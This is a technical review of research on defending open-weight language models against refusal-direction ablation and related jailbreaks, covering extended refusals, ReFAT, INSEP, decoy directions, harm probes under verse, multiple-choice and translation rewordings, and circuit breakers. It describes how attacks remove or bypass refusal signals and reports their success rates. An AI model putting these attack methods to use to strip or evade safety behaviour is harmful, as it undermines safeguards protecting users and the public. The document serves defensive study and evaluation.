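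These are small experiments on one model family, in English. The derivation covers only the first token of a refusal under supervised fine-tuning, not later tokens, RLHF or DPO. The attacker in these tests removed only one direction, which works less well against refusals spread over several. An attacker who removed several might do better. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence, and Kim and Kim found that varying the stock phrase made some models answer more requests that were plainly harmful.

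### Longer refusals

A more thorough change to the text is to stop opening with a refusal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write "extended refusals" to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then gives an ethical reason, so the first token depends on the subject. For example, the reply to a question about phishing starts by explaining email spoofing. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture, supervising only the output text.

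They then recomputed the candidate directions on each fine-tuned model and ablated the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. A judge model scored the replies to 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals, original model | Original, after ablation | Refusals, extended-refusal model | Extended-refusal model, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
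| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, though the models became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. After this training, ablation did more damage to general ability. It lowered the extended-refusal Llama's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the original, and only 89.1% of the replies remained coherent.

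The refusal rates may overstate how well the method works. The judge classified replies only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview would count as a refusal even if no refusal followed it. The main comparison is also with the original chat models, which were not trained on the 4,289 extra harmful prompts, so some of the gain could come from the additional safety training rather than the form of the refusals.

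Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, which ablation reduced less in the extended-refusal models. In the extended-refusal Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell by 13.4%, compared with 37.8% in the original. This explanation fits Llama less well. After ablation, the original Llama refused far less than the extended-refusal version but still had the larger distance (83.3 compared with 61.0), so distance alone can't be what keeps a model refusing.

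### Training with the direction removed

Another approach trains the model to give ordinary refusals while its refusal direction is removed. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) ablates the direction on harmful training prompts. A model that can refuse only through that direction then has a high loss, so training strengthens whatever else can produce a refusal. DeepRefusal removes the direction at random during fine-tuning to teach the model to rebuild its refusal afterwards. Both methods intervene in the activations, but their loss depends on the output text.

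*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95%.

ReFAT's effectiveness has varied in later tests. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Ablation succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But the ReFAT model answered only 60.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 94.8%. The researchers also trained ReFAT versions of five other models, and ablation's success rate ranged from zero on Yi-1.5-9B to 57.6% on Mistral-7B.

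Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT on eight models and found that it made them less safe on average. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the attacked ReFAT models averaged 0.586 and the undefended ones 0.499. The method's default settings may not have suited these models, but a search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B found none that clearly beat the undefended model. Their reimplementation could also differ from the original in ways that affect the results. At most, one can conclude that ReFAT can work against standard ablation, with results that depend heavily on the model and the training run.

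This kind of training also does not always spread refusal over more directions. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of one 7-billion-parameter model left refusal concentrated in a few directions and moved it to an earlier layer.

### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains the model so that the attacker's estimate of the direction is nearly useless. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan Chase, project each activation $h(x)$ onto the normalised difference in means, $p(x) = h(x)^\top \hat r$, and define the separability of a harmful set $U$ and a harmless set $S$ as

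$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

Suppose the harmful activations average 7 units along the direction and the harmless ones 2, each with a variance of 1. Then $d = 25/2 = 12.5$. If training moves the averages to 4.6 and 4.4, $d$ falls to 0.02. Halving every activation would leave $d$ unchanged, so the model can't reduce it just by scaling down its activations.

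A model could also reduce $d$ by ceasing to refuse anything. The full loss therefore includes three terms on the output text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d \frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training, and the $\lambda$ weights set the importance of each term. The term $\mathcal{R}$ trains the model to keep giving its own earlier refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ does the same for its answers to harmless requests. The term $\mathcal{P}$ trains it to refuse even after an agreeable opening, as Qi and colleagues did. At each step, an algorithm draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, so that training concentrates on the remaining differences.

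On Llama-3.2-1B, the separation along the attacker's direction almost vanished. Before training, a randomly chosen harmful prompt lay further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. Yet a different direction, chosen to account for the spread of the activations, still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Even with that second direction ablated, the defended model gave hardly any harmful answers.

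The second direction also separated the prompts perfectly in the undefended model, but ablating it there caused less harm than ablating the difference in means (0.395 against 0.540). So the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones is not necessarily the one that controls refusal. Brugere and colleagues found that the second direction separated the prompts from the first layer onwards, before any refusal processing, and think it tracks the content of the prompt.

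Their benchmark covers eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and five attacks. Four of the attacks remove directions through the weights, and the fifth supplies an agreeable opening. Because a model that produces nonsense also does little harm, the researchers combined harm with three measures of reply quality and the share of the MMLU score that the model retained:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{false refusals}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{MMLU}}{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

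Directness is the share of replies that address the request. The table compares INSEP with ReFAT and ART, another method that trains refusals to survive ablation. ART is meant to supplement other defences, so testing it alone may understate its value.

| Defence | Average harm under attack | Combined score, average over attacks | Combined score, most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
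| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |

INSEP had the highest combined score on all eight models when averaged over attacks, although it barely beat ART on Mistral-7B. Its main drawback is false refusals, which vary by model. They rose only from about 5% to 6% on Qwen2.5-7B but reached about 22% on Phi-4, while no undefended model exceeded about 10%.

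None of these defences helps much against someone who retrains the model. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, the defended Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.717 for harm and the undefended one 0.727. The other defences did about as badly.

### Decoys and aliases

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal mechanism in place and add a false signal for the attacker to find. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization, takes over a few neurons that have little influence on the model. Each neuron reads the activation's component $a$ along the refusal direction and adds

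$$\delta(a) = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the activation. The direction $u$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction, $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The addition is small when $a$ is negative and grows roughly with $a^2$ when it is large, so harmful prompts receive a much larger decoy than harmless ones.

An attacker who subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful one then finds mostly the decoy. If the difference contains 5 units of refusal and 20 units of decoy, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is $5/\sqrt{5^2 + 20^2}$, or about 0.24. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound on this similarity, which shrinks as the decoy gets stronger. The bound does not guarantee that refusal survives, because the ablation still makes the harmful and harmless averages equal at that layer, so the method needs experimental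 testing.

Standard ablation succeeded on 1.8% of requests to Llama-3-8B with the decoys and on 85.1% without them. Decoys in random directions, without the optimisation, only reduced the rate to 72.3%. With the optimised decoys, the average success rate on six model families stayed at or below 8%. A run takes about two minutes on one processor, while the trained defences tested alongside it take one to fifteen hours. Llama's score on MT-Bench fell from 7.89 to 7.38, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

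Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hides the refusal signal with two edits to the model's weights. The first changes the weights that write refusal-related components into the activations, so that they write small random vectors instead. The second adjusts the weights that later layers use to read the activations, so that those layers produce nearly the same output as before.

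Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. After ablation, the score on Gemma-2-9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the aliases and from 7.2 to −1.3 with them, so the defence prevented much of the drop. On Llama-3-8B the attack seems to have been weak, since the undefended model still scored 5.7 after ablation, and the aliases raised this only to 7.8. The defence did little damage to Llama but considerable damage to Gemma, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56% to 34%.

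In Brugere and colleagues' benchmark, models with aliases had a low average harm of 0.162, partly because they had stopped giving useful replies. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of replies addressed the request, and the average combined score was lower than with no defence.

Truong points out that aliases are pointless if the original weights are already public, because an attacker can use those instead. The same is true of any protection a developer adds after releasing a model's weights.

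### When the attacker measures again

One objection to all these defences is that they were tested too narrowly. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier papers and found that each defence had been tested against at most one ablation attack. A defence that withstands the removal of one estimate of where refusal is represented may only have moved refusal to a place that a new estimate would find.

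Muhamed and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker ablate a direction, remeasure the difference in means on the altered model, and repeat this up to eight times. They also used an automated weight-editing tool that searches over many versions of the attack. The table shows their results on Llama-3-8B, including circuit breakers and RepBend, another defence that trains the activations. In the repeated-ablation test, the decoy model used several groups of decoys.

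| Defence | ASR, standard ablation | Highest ASR, repeated ablation | ASR, automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | not reported | 88.7% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% |

The four defences looked about equally good under standard ablation. Under repeated ablation, all of them failed on most requests, and the automated search removed nearly all of ReFAT's protection. The repeated attack also left the attacker with a less capable model. After eight rounds, the decoy model scored 5.82 on MT-Bench and the ReFAT model scored 4.01, both well below the undefended model's 7.89.

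Designers of decoys can prepare for attackers who remove several directions, but this weakens the individual decoys. With a fixed amount of decoy signal $B$, the $k$-th strongest decoy can be at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, so spreading the signal over four directions halves its maximum strength in each. In the experiments, using four groups of decoys instead of one raised the success rate of a single-direction attack from 10% to 27%.

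INSEP was more robust when Brugere and colleagues changed how the attacker estimated the direction, though they tested this mainly on Llama-3.2-1B. When the attacker used prompts from a dataset that INSEP had not trained on, ablation produced a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. INSEP normally trains on the activation at one token, and estimating the direction at other tokens raised the harm score to at most 0.128. An attacker who could search over both tokens and layers reached 0.328, well below the undefended model's 0.795. Training on five token positions instead of one reduced this score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

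These results are good evidence that INSEP does more than defeat one estimate of the refusal direction, but they come from its designers. Most of the attacks used prompts from largely the same sources as INSEP's training data. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who uses gradient descent on the defended model to find a direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended ones. Their benchmark left out extended refusals, DeepRefusal and decoys, so nobody has yet compared all these defences under the same attacks. Among models in general release, Young found that newer open models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors.

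### Effects on attacks that use only text

Refusals that are hard to ablate are not necessarily hard to evade, because someone can rewrite a request as a poem without estimating a refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues also tested text-only attacks on their versions of Llama-3-8B, including repeated rewriting of the request and an automated search for a string that suppresses refusal.

| Defence | ASR, repeated rewriting | ASR, automated string search |
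|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 27.7% |
| ReFAT | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Decoys | 37.5% | 1.7% |

The decoys stopped the search attack almost entirely, while ReFAT did not help against it. The attack may work by suppressing the same signal that ablation removes. Rewriting the requests still succeeded about a third of the time with either defence. ReFAT's figure was lower, but that may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, since it also declined many harmless prompts. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that attacks that work through meaning need other defences, such as input filters. They did not test a fixed change of style, such as verse or the past tense.

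### Where the two kinds of training overlap

The critics' distinction between training outputs and training representations is hard to apply to these methods. The extended-refusal method changes only the training text, yet it protects against an attack on the activations. ReFAT and DeepRefusal alter the activations during training but compute their loss from the text. INSEP has loss terms for both outputs and representations, and Brugere and colleagues measured how much each contributes.

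One version of INSEP was trained on Qwen2.5-7B without the separability term and with randomly selected prompts, leaving only the terms that supervise output text. Harm under standard ablation was 0.430, compared with 0.801 for the undefended model and 0.052 for the full method. Supervising text therefore produced about half of the improvement on that attack, and targeting the activations produced the rest. The text terms included refusals after agreeable openings, so even this version was deeper than the usual refusal training.

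Labunets's results suggest why text can have such an effect. Every loss on the output text also sends gradients through the activations, and the wording of the refusals helps determine whether those gradients point in one direction or several. Changing the refusal text can therefore change the geometry of the representations, so refusal training and representation-level defence are not entirely separate approaches. Ablation easily removes a stock refusal, but it may not remove every refusal learned from text as easily.

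## Whether the model still recognises harm when the style changes

The case for defences that act on activations depends on the model's signal of harm remaining in place when a rewording gets past the refusal. But a restyled request could succeed for any of three reasons: the model might register the harm and answer anyway, register it only weakly or only after it has started to answer, or not register it at all.

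If the model recognises the harm but answers anyway, a classifier that reads its activations could block the request before the reply begins, and further training could connect the signal of harm in those activations to refusal. A weak signal would require a more sensitive classifier, which would also block more harmless requests. A signal that appears only after the reply begins couldn't be used to screen prompts, but a defence could still monitor the reply or disrupt the activations that produce it. If there is no signal, the developer would have to train the model to recognise harm in that style or rely on filters outside the model.

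### Separating harm from refusal

To distinguish harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues used harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of the user's request and at the last chat-template marker after it. At the last token of the request, the harmful requests that the model answered lay near other harmful requests. At the last marker, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers therefore measure harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

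Their harm score averages over the $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at the last token of the request, and the two $\mu$ vectors are the average activations for known harmful and known harmless requests. A positive score means the request's activation is closer to the harmful average.

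Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for harmfulness and 100% for refusal, so refusal rates alone could not show that the two directions have different effects.

To separate the model's recognition of harm from its inclination to refuse, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that represents the request as harmful should reply "Certainly", whereas one that is only inclined to refuse should reply "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".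 Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences the model's judgement of a request and that the refusal direction mostly doesn't. The comparison was not perfectly even, though. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template markers, because adding it to the request tokens alone had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for different models.

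### Which jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts that had already worked on each model. The table shows how often the harm score was positive. The last column checks for false alarms, using harmless questions that the model had refused.

| Model | Automatically found suffix | Ready-made framing, such as role-play | Persuasive rewording | Harmful request answered without a jailbreak | Harmless question refused |
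|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 59.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% | 8.4% |

Adversarial suffixes almost never removed the harm signal, so they seem to work by suppressing refusal. Persuasion is closer to a style change because it rewrites the whole request, and it moved the score to the harmless side in a quarter to more than half of cases. But persuasion also changes the apparent purpose of the request, so a lower score doesn't show that an unfamiliar style hid the harm.

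When the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models answered new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. Removing refusals this way may therefore leave the model's recognition of harm intact.

The scores depend a good deal on which examples are used to compute the two averages. Some of the harmless examples came from XSTest, which also supplied the refused harmless questions, so the low rate of false alarms may make the method look better than it is. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where many texts are not clear requests, the Qwen2 score identified only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. The activations evidently contained information about harm that the original averages did not capture.

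One reason may be that models represent different kinds of harm along different directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed the model's judgement of only 32% of requests involving hate, harassment or violence, while subtracting the direction for that category changed its judgement of all of them. If a model has several signals of harm, a change of style could weaken some without affecting others.

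*HARC* (2026) reports a similar mixture for other attacks. While the model processed the prompt, a role-play attack suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Automated rewriting of the request had roughly the opposite effect, and disguising the request as program code suppressed both directions. While the model wrote its reply, both directions recovered strongly under role-play and rewriting, but only moderately under the code disguise. For some attacks, then, whether the model registers harm depends on whether this is measured during the prompt or during the reply.

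### A signal that appears during the reply

*Any-Depth Alignment*, by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, examines the signal within the reply. The researchers inserted the chat-template markers that normally open the assistant's turn into unfinished replies and read the activations at those markers. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's values. The training data came from 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens up to a depth of 500 tokens.

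On held-out conversations, the probe reached over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently less accurate. Information about the preceding text seems easier to read at the inserted markers than elsewhere, perhaps because safety training has made the model compute whether to refuse at those tokens.

The markers also changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time when given 100 tokens of a harmful answer to continue. With the markers inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. The unmodified Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time after 500 tokens, and a version with Qi and colleagues' deeper refusal training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The probe flagged nearly all of these replies.

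In a distilled DeepSeek model, the probe identified harmful replies nearly 100% of the time, even though inserting the template markers often failed to make the model refuse. At least in this model, the activations contained more than a decision to refuse. This counts against the explanation that the probe detects only readiness to refuse, with no separate judgement of harm, which was plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the markers mainly encode refusal.

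This experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model recognises the original request as harmful, because the harmful answer is already in the context when the markers appear, and the model could be recognising only that. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless cases were entangled immediately after the prompt and became increasingly separate later. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can hide a difference that a probe on all the dimensions would find. Their finding is still consistent with the recovery during the reply that *HARC* reports.

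The layer being checked matters as well as the token, because later layers incorporate more context, which can change a word's meaning after an early check has passed it.

A late signal suits a defence that monitors or disrupts the reply. Zhang and colleagues report that their defence cut the average success rate of several automated prompt attacks, including attacks that rewrite the request, from over 50% to under 3%. They did not test verse or changes of tense, but the defence may also work against these because it can act on a harmful answer even if the wording of the request hid the harm.

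### Attention to poems

The most direct study of verse, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, seems at first to show that models lose track of harm in it. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B about 1,200 harmful prompts in prose and again in verse, and the verse versions got harmful answers far more often. They recorded the attention from the first 50 tokens of each reply to different parts of the prompt. To compare prompts of different lengths, they took the strongest attention from any head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) and averaged it within each combination of three stages of the reply, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation, which gave 72 numbers per prompt.

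A linear probe on these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the reply would be harmful reached only 67.3% within prose and 65.8% within verse, where guessing would score about 50%. The prompts clustered by literary form, not by outcome. The researchers conclude that verse changes how the model processes a prompt, and that this change is largely independent of how the model detects harmful content.

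The data do not support the claim about detection, because every prompt was harmful. If Qwen recognised the harm in all of them but refused only some, the signal of harm would be present throughout, so it could not help a probe predict refusal, and the results would look much the same. They could also look the same if Qwen recognised none of the harm. Testing recognition requires harmless poems as well as harmful ones.

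Attention weights are also a poor place to look for recognition. An attention head adds to the activation at position $i$ a weighted sum

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input at token $j$, the matrix $V$ selects and transforms the information in it, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights record how much the head takes from each token but not what it takes. Two prompts can have identical weights and still produce very different activations, because the inputs differ. The MLP step then transforms the result further, and the 72 numbers include nothing from that step. They also average layers 7 to 39 together, although these are most of the model's 40 layers and include the middle layers, where refusal directions often work best. A strong harm signal in the activations could leave almost no trace in such features.

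Some of the 98.5% for literary form may come from length, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and a head that spreads its attention over more tokens gives less to each. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only attention, in one model, and propose looking in the activations for a direction that represents poetic processing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes measurements that would help. It separates the vectors that the attention and MLP steps add at each layer, then tests how well a linear classifier can detect harmfulness from each one and how much each changes the evidence of refusal.

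In a smaller experiment, the researchers added or removed individual poetic devices in 30 pairs of prose and verse prompts. On average, about 16% of outcomes changed. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but the researchers attribute all seven to vocabulary changes that the rhyme required. This suggests that Qwen's refusals depended partly on explicit words. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm signal disappeared with those words or remained without triggering a refusal.

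### When the answer has to be a letter

Changing the required answer format can suppress refusal even when the dangerous subject is stated plainly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of questions from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. On the multiple-choice versions, both models were about as accurate on questions they had refused in open form as on those they had answered.

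In Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. Their multiple-choice versions scored about 0.035 to 0.038, and harmless questions about 0.03, so by this measure the multiple-choice versions looked almost harmless. The difference between open and multiple-choice questions was much weaker in Qwen, which had refused few questions to begin with.

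The main cause was the instruction to answer with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction lowered the probability of a refusal's usual first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. To see why, the researchers translated each layer's activation into a prediction of the next word. With open questions, the tendency to refuse built up gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, it never built up, and the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18.

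Choosing an answer letter may compete with refusing. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling similar numbers of other heads had little effect. So competition accounts for some of the suppression of refusal, though refusal remained far below its level for open questions. The intervention did not restore refusal in Qwen.

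None of these measurements covers a harmfulness direction, so Llama may still have represented the requests as harmful when the refusal direction was barely active. The multiple-choice format also changes more than style, because choosing a letter is a different task from explaining an answer and usually reveals less information. Still, a monitor that relies on the refusal direction could miss harmful requests, since the answer format alone can almost eliminate activity along that direction. A monitor that measures harmfulness at the end of the request might still work.

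### Harm in other languages

Translation is in one respect a cleaner test than verse, because it can keep both the content and the apparent purpose of a request. For *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues paired 385 harmful English prompts with harmless ones of similar structure and length, and produced versions in 18 languages. They grouped the languages by how much training text was probably available. With ordinary translation, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in the languages with the most text to over 70% in the two groups with the least. They counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, so some of the increase may come from replies that misunderstood the request.

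They trained separate harm probes for each language and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). In all but the group with the least text, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. This was true even of languages such as Turkish and Hindi, whose group had far fewer refusals, so the models often seem to have represented the prompts as harmful without refusing them. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers, so the harm signal there was weak or absent.

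A model may fail to recognise harm in a Zulu request because it barely understands Zulu. This differs from missing the harm in an English poem that it understands well enough to answer. The Zulu result is therefore weak evidence about how models handle familiar languages in unfamiliar styles.

The high AUCs also don't show that the signal is the same in every language. A probe trained on Turkish prompts can succeed in Turkish using a direction that carries little information about harm in English. Ifebi and colleagues compared the spaces spanned by the probes and found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and the other well-resourced languages, and of about 85 to 90 degrees for the least-resourced group. They conclude that harm representations are not universal across languages. But probes trained on a few hundred prompts in thousands of dimensions may differ even when they detect the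 same thing, so it would help to compare these angles with the angle between two probes trained on different English prompts.

Angles alone can also be a poor guide to how well a probe performs. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models that developers had trained further. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. This shows that a moderate rotation need not disable a probe, but it doesn't settle what happens between languages, because the model changed while the prompts stayed the same.

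### What a harm probe reads

Even a probe with nearly perfect test accuracy may not be detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish one set of malicious prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but only 0% to 30.5% on malicious prompts from HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% on those from AdvBench.

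An accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned a feature that consistently led to the wrong label. A likely candidate is whether the prompt is a question or an instruction. One of the malicious training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned this difference would do well in training but then classify harmful instructions as harmless.

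The researchers tested for such habits by replacing the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. Probes trained on the original prompts correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the altered ones as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Both versions were harmless, so the probes were reacting to the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions as harmful. A classifier based only on word counts did almost as well as the probes on data from the training sources.

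These failures show that the probes had learned surface patterns, but the activations may still contain other information. A probe can learn any difference between the two sets of training prompts, and phrasing was an easy one. Tsatsos made the task harder by training on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and testing on kinds of prompt left out of training. The probes then beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a separate test set the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of safe prompts that sounded harmful. So activations contain information about harm that is hard to get from the words alone, but probes also rely on how harmful a prompt seems, which a style change is likely to alter.

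### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would use the same harmful requests written in several styles, such as plain prose, verse, the past tense and legal language, each paired with a harmless request in the same style. Researchers would train a probe to detect harm from the model's activations in one style, then test it on different requests in the others. They would read the activations at the end of the request and during the reply, and analyse the requests the model refused separately from those it answered. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained the same way on the text alone would show how much the activations add.

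Existing studies cover parts of this design. Wang and colleagues tested probes on new datasets, but the datasets differed in content as well as form. Sorokoletova and colleagues matched prose with verse but used no harmless prompts. Ifebi and colleagues have suitable pairs in 18 languages, and training their probes on English and testing them on the other languages would come close to the full design.

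The test would also need to report how many requests in each style the original threshold blocks, because a style can shift all the activations together without lowering the AUC. Suppose that a probe gives harmful prose a score of 3 and harmless prose a score of −1, and the defence blocks anything above 0. If verse lowers every score by 4, harmful verse scores −1 and harmless verse −5. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the defence blocks no harmful verse.

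If a probe trained on prose detected most of the harmful poems that the model answered, the model would be representing the harm without refusing. If the probe detected them only during the reply, the signal would be late. If even a probe trained on verse did no better than chance, the activations would probably hold little usable information about the harm. If the probe trained on verse succeeded where the one trained on prose failed, the model would represent harm differently in different styles, and a defence based on its activations would need examples of each style, much as refusal training does.

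## Circuit breakers and how they work

Nobody has settled whether a model still represents a request as harmful when its style changes. A defence can partly avoid this question by acting on the reply. To answer a request for harmful instructions, the model has to compute them at some point, even if the request is written in verse. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers around this idea in 2024. Their main version, representation rerouting, changes the activations that lead to a harmful reply so that the model can no longer produce one from them. They argue that a developer then needs to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, which is a smaller task than covering every input that could lead to them.

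### The training data

Rerouting needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material, and training changes the model's activations on it. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before.

To build the circuit breaker set, the researchers had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers across many categories. They planned to test on HarmBench, so they discarded any example whose wording overlapped too much with a HarmBench request. The filter compared only wording, so the training set could still cover the same subjects as the test.

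The retain set combines ordinary conversations from UltraChat with prompts from XSTest, the benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest is therefore a poor test of false refusals for any circuit-breaker model trained on this data. For Llama-3, which already refused most harmful requests, the retain set also included examples of refusals.

Llama-3 already refuses harmful requests, so when it reads one followed by a harmful answer, its activations may still be largely those of a model about to refuse. Training on such text could damage the refusals and leave the internal states that produce harmful answers unchanged. The researchers therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that prompted them. With no request to react to, the model processes the answer much as it would after an attack had bypassed its refusal.

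On Llama-3, adding answers without requests lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but the model lost some of its general ability. Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, had little refusal training to protect, so the researchers added neither the answers without requests nor the refusals.

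### The rerouting loss

Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that can change. The changes go into adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights. Let $h$ be the original model's activation for a token of harmful text, and $h'$ the changing model's activation for the same token at the same layer. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

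The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. The copies start out identical, so the angle is 0 degrees and the loss is 1. At 60 degrees the loss is 0.5, and at 90 degrees it is 0. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, but the cut-off keeps the loss at 0.

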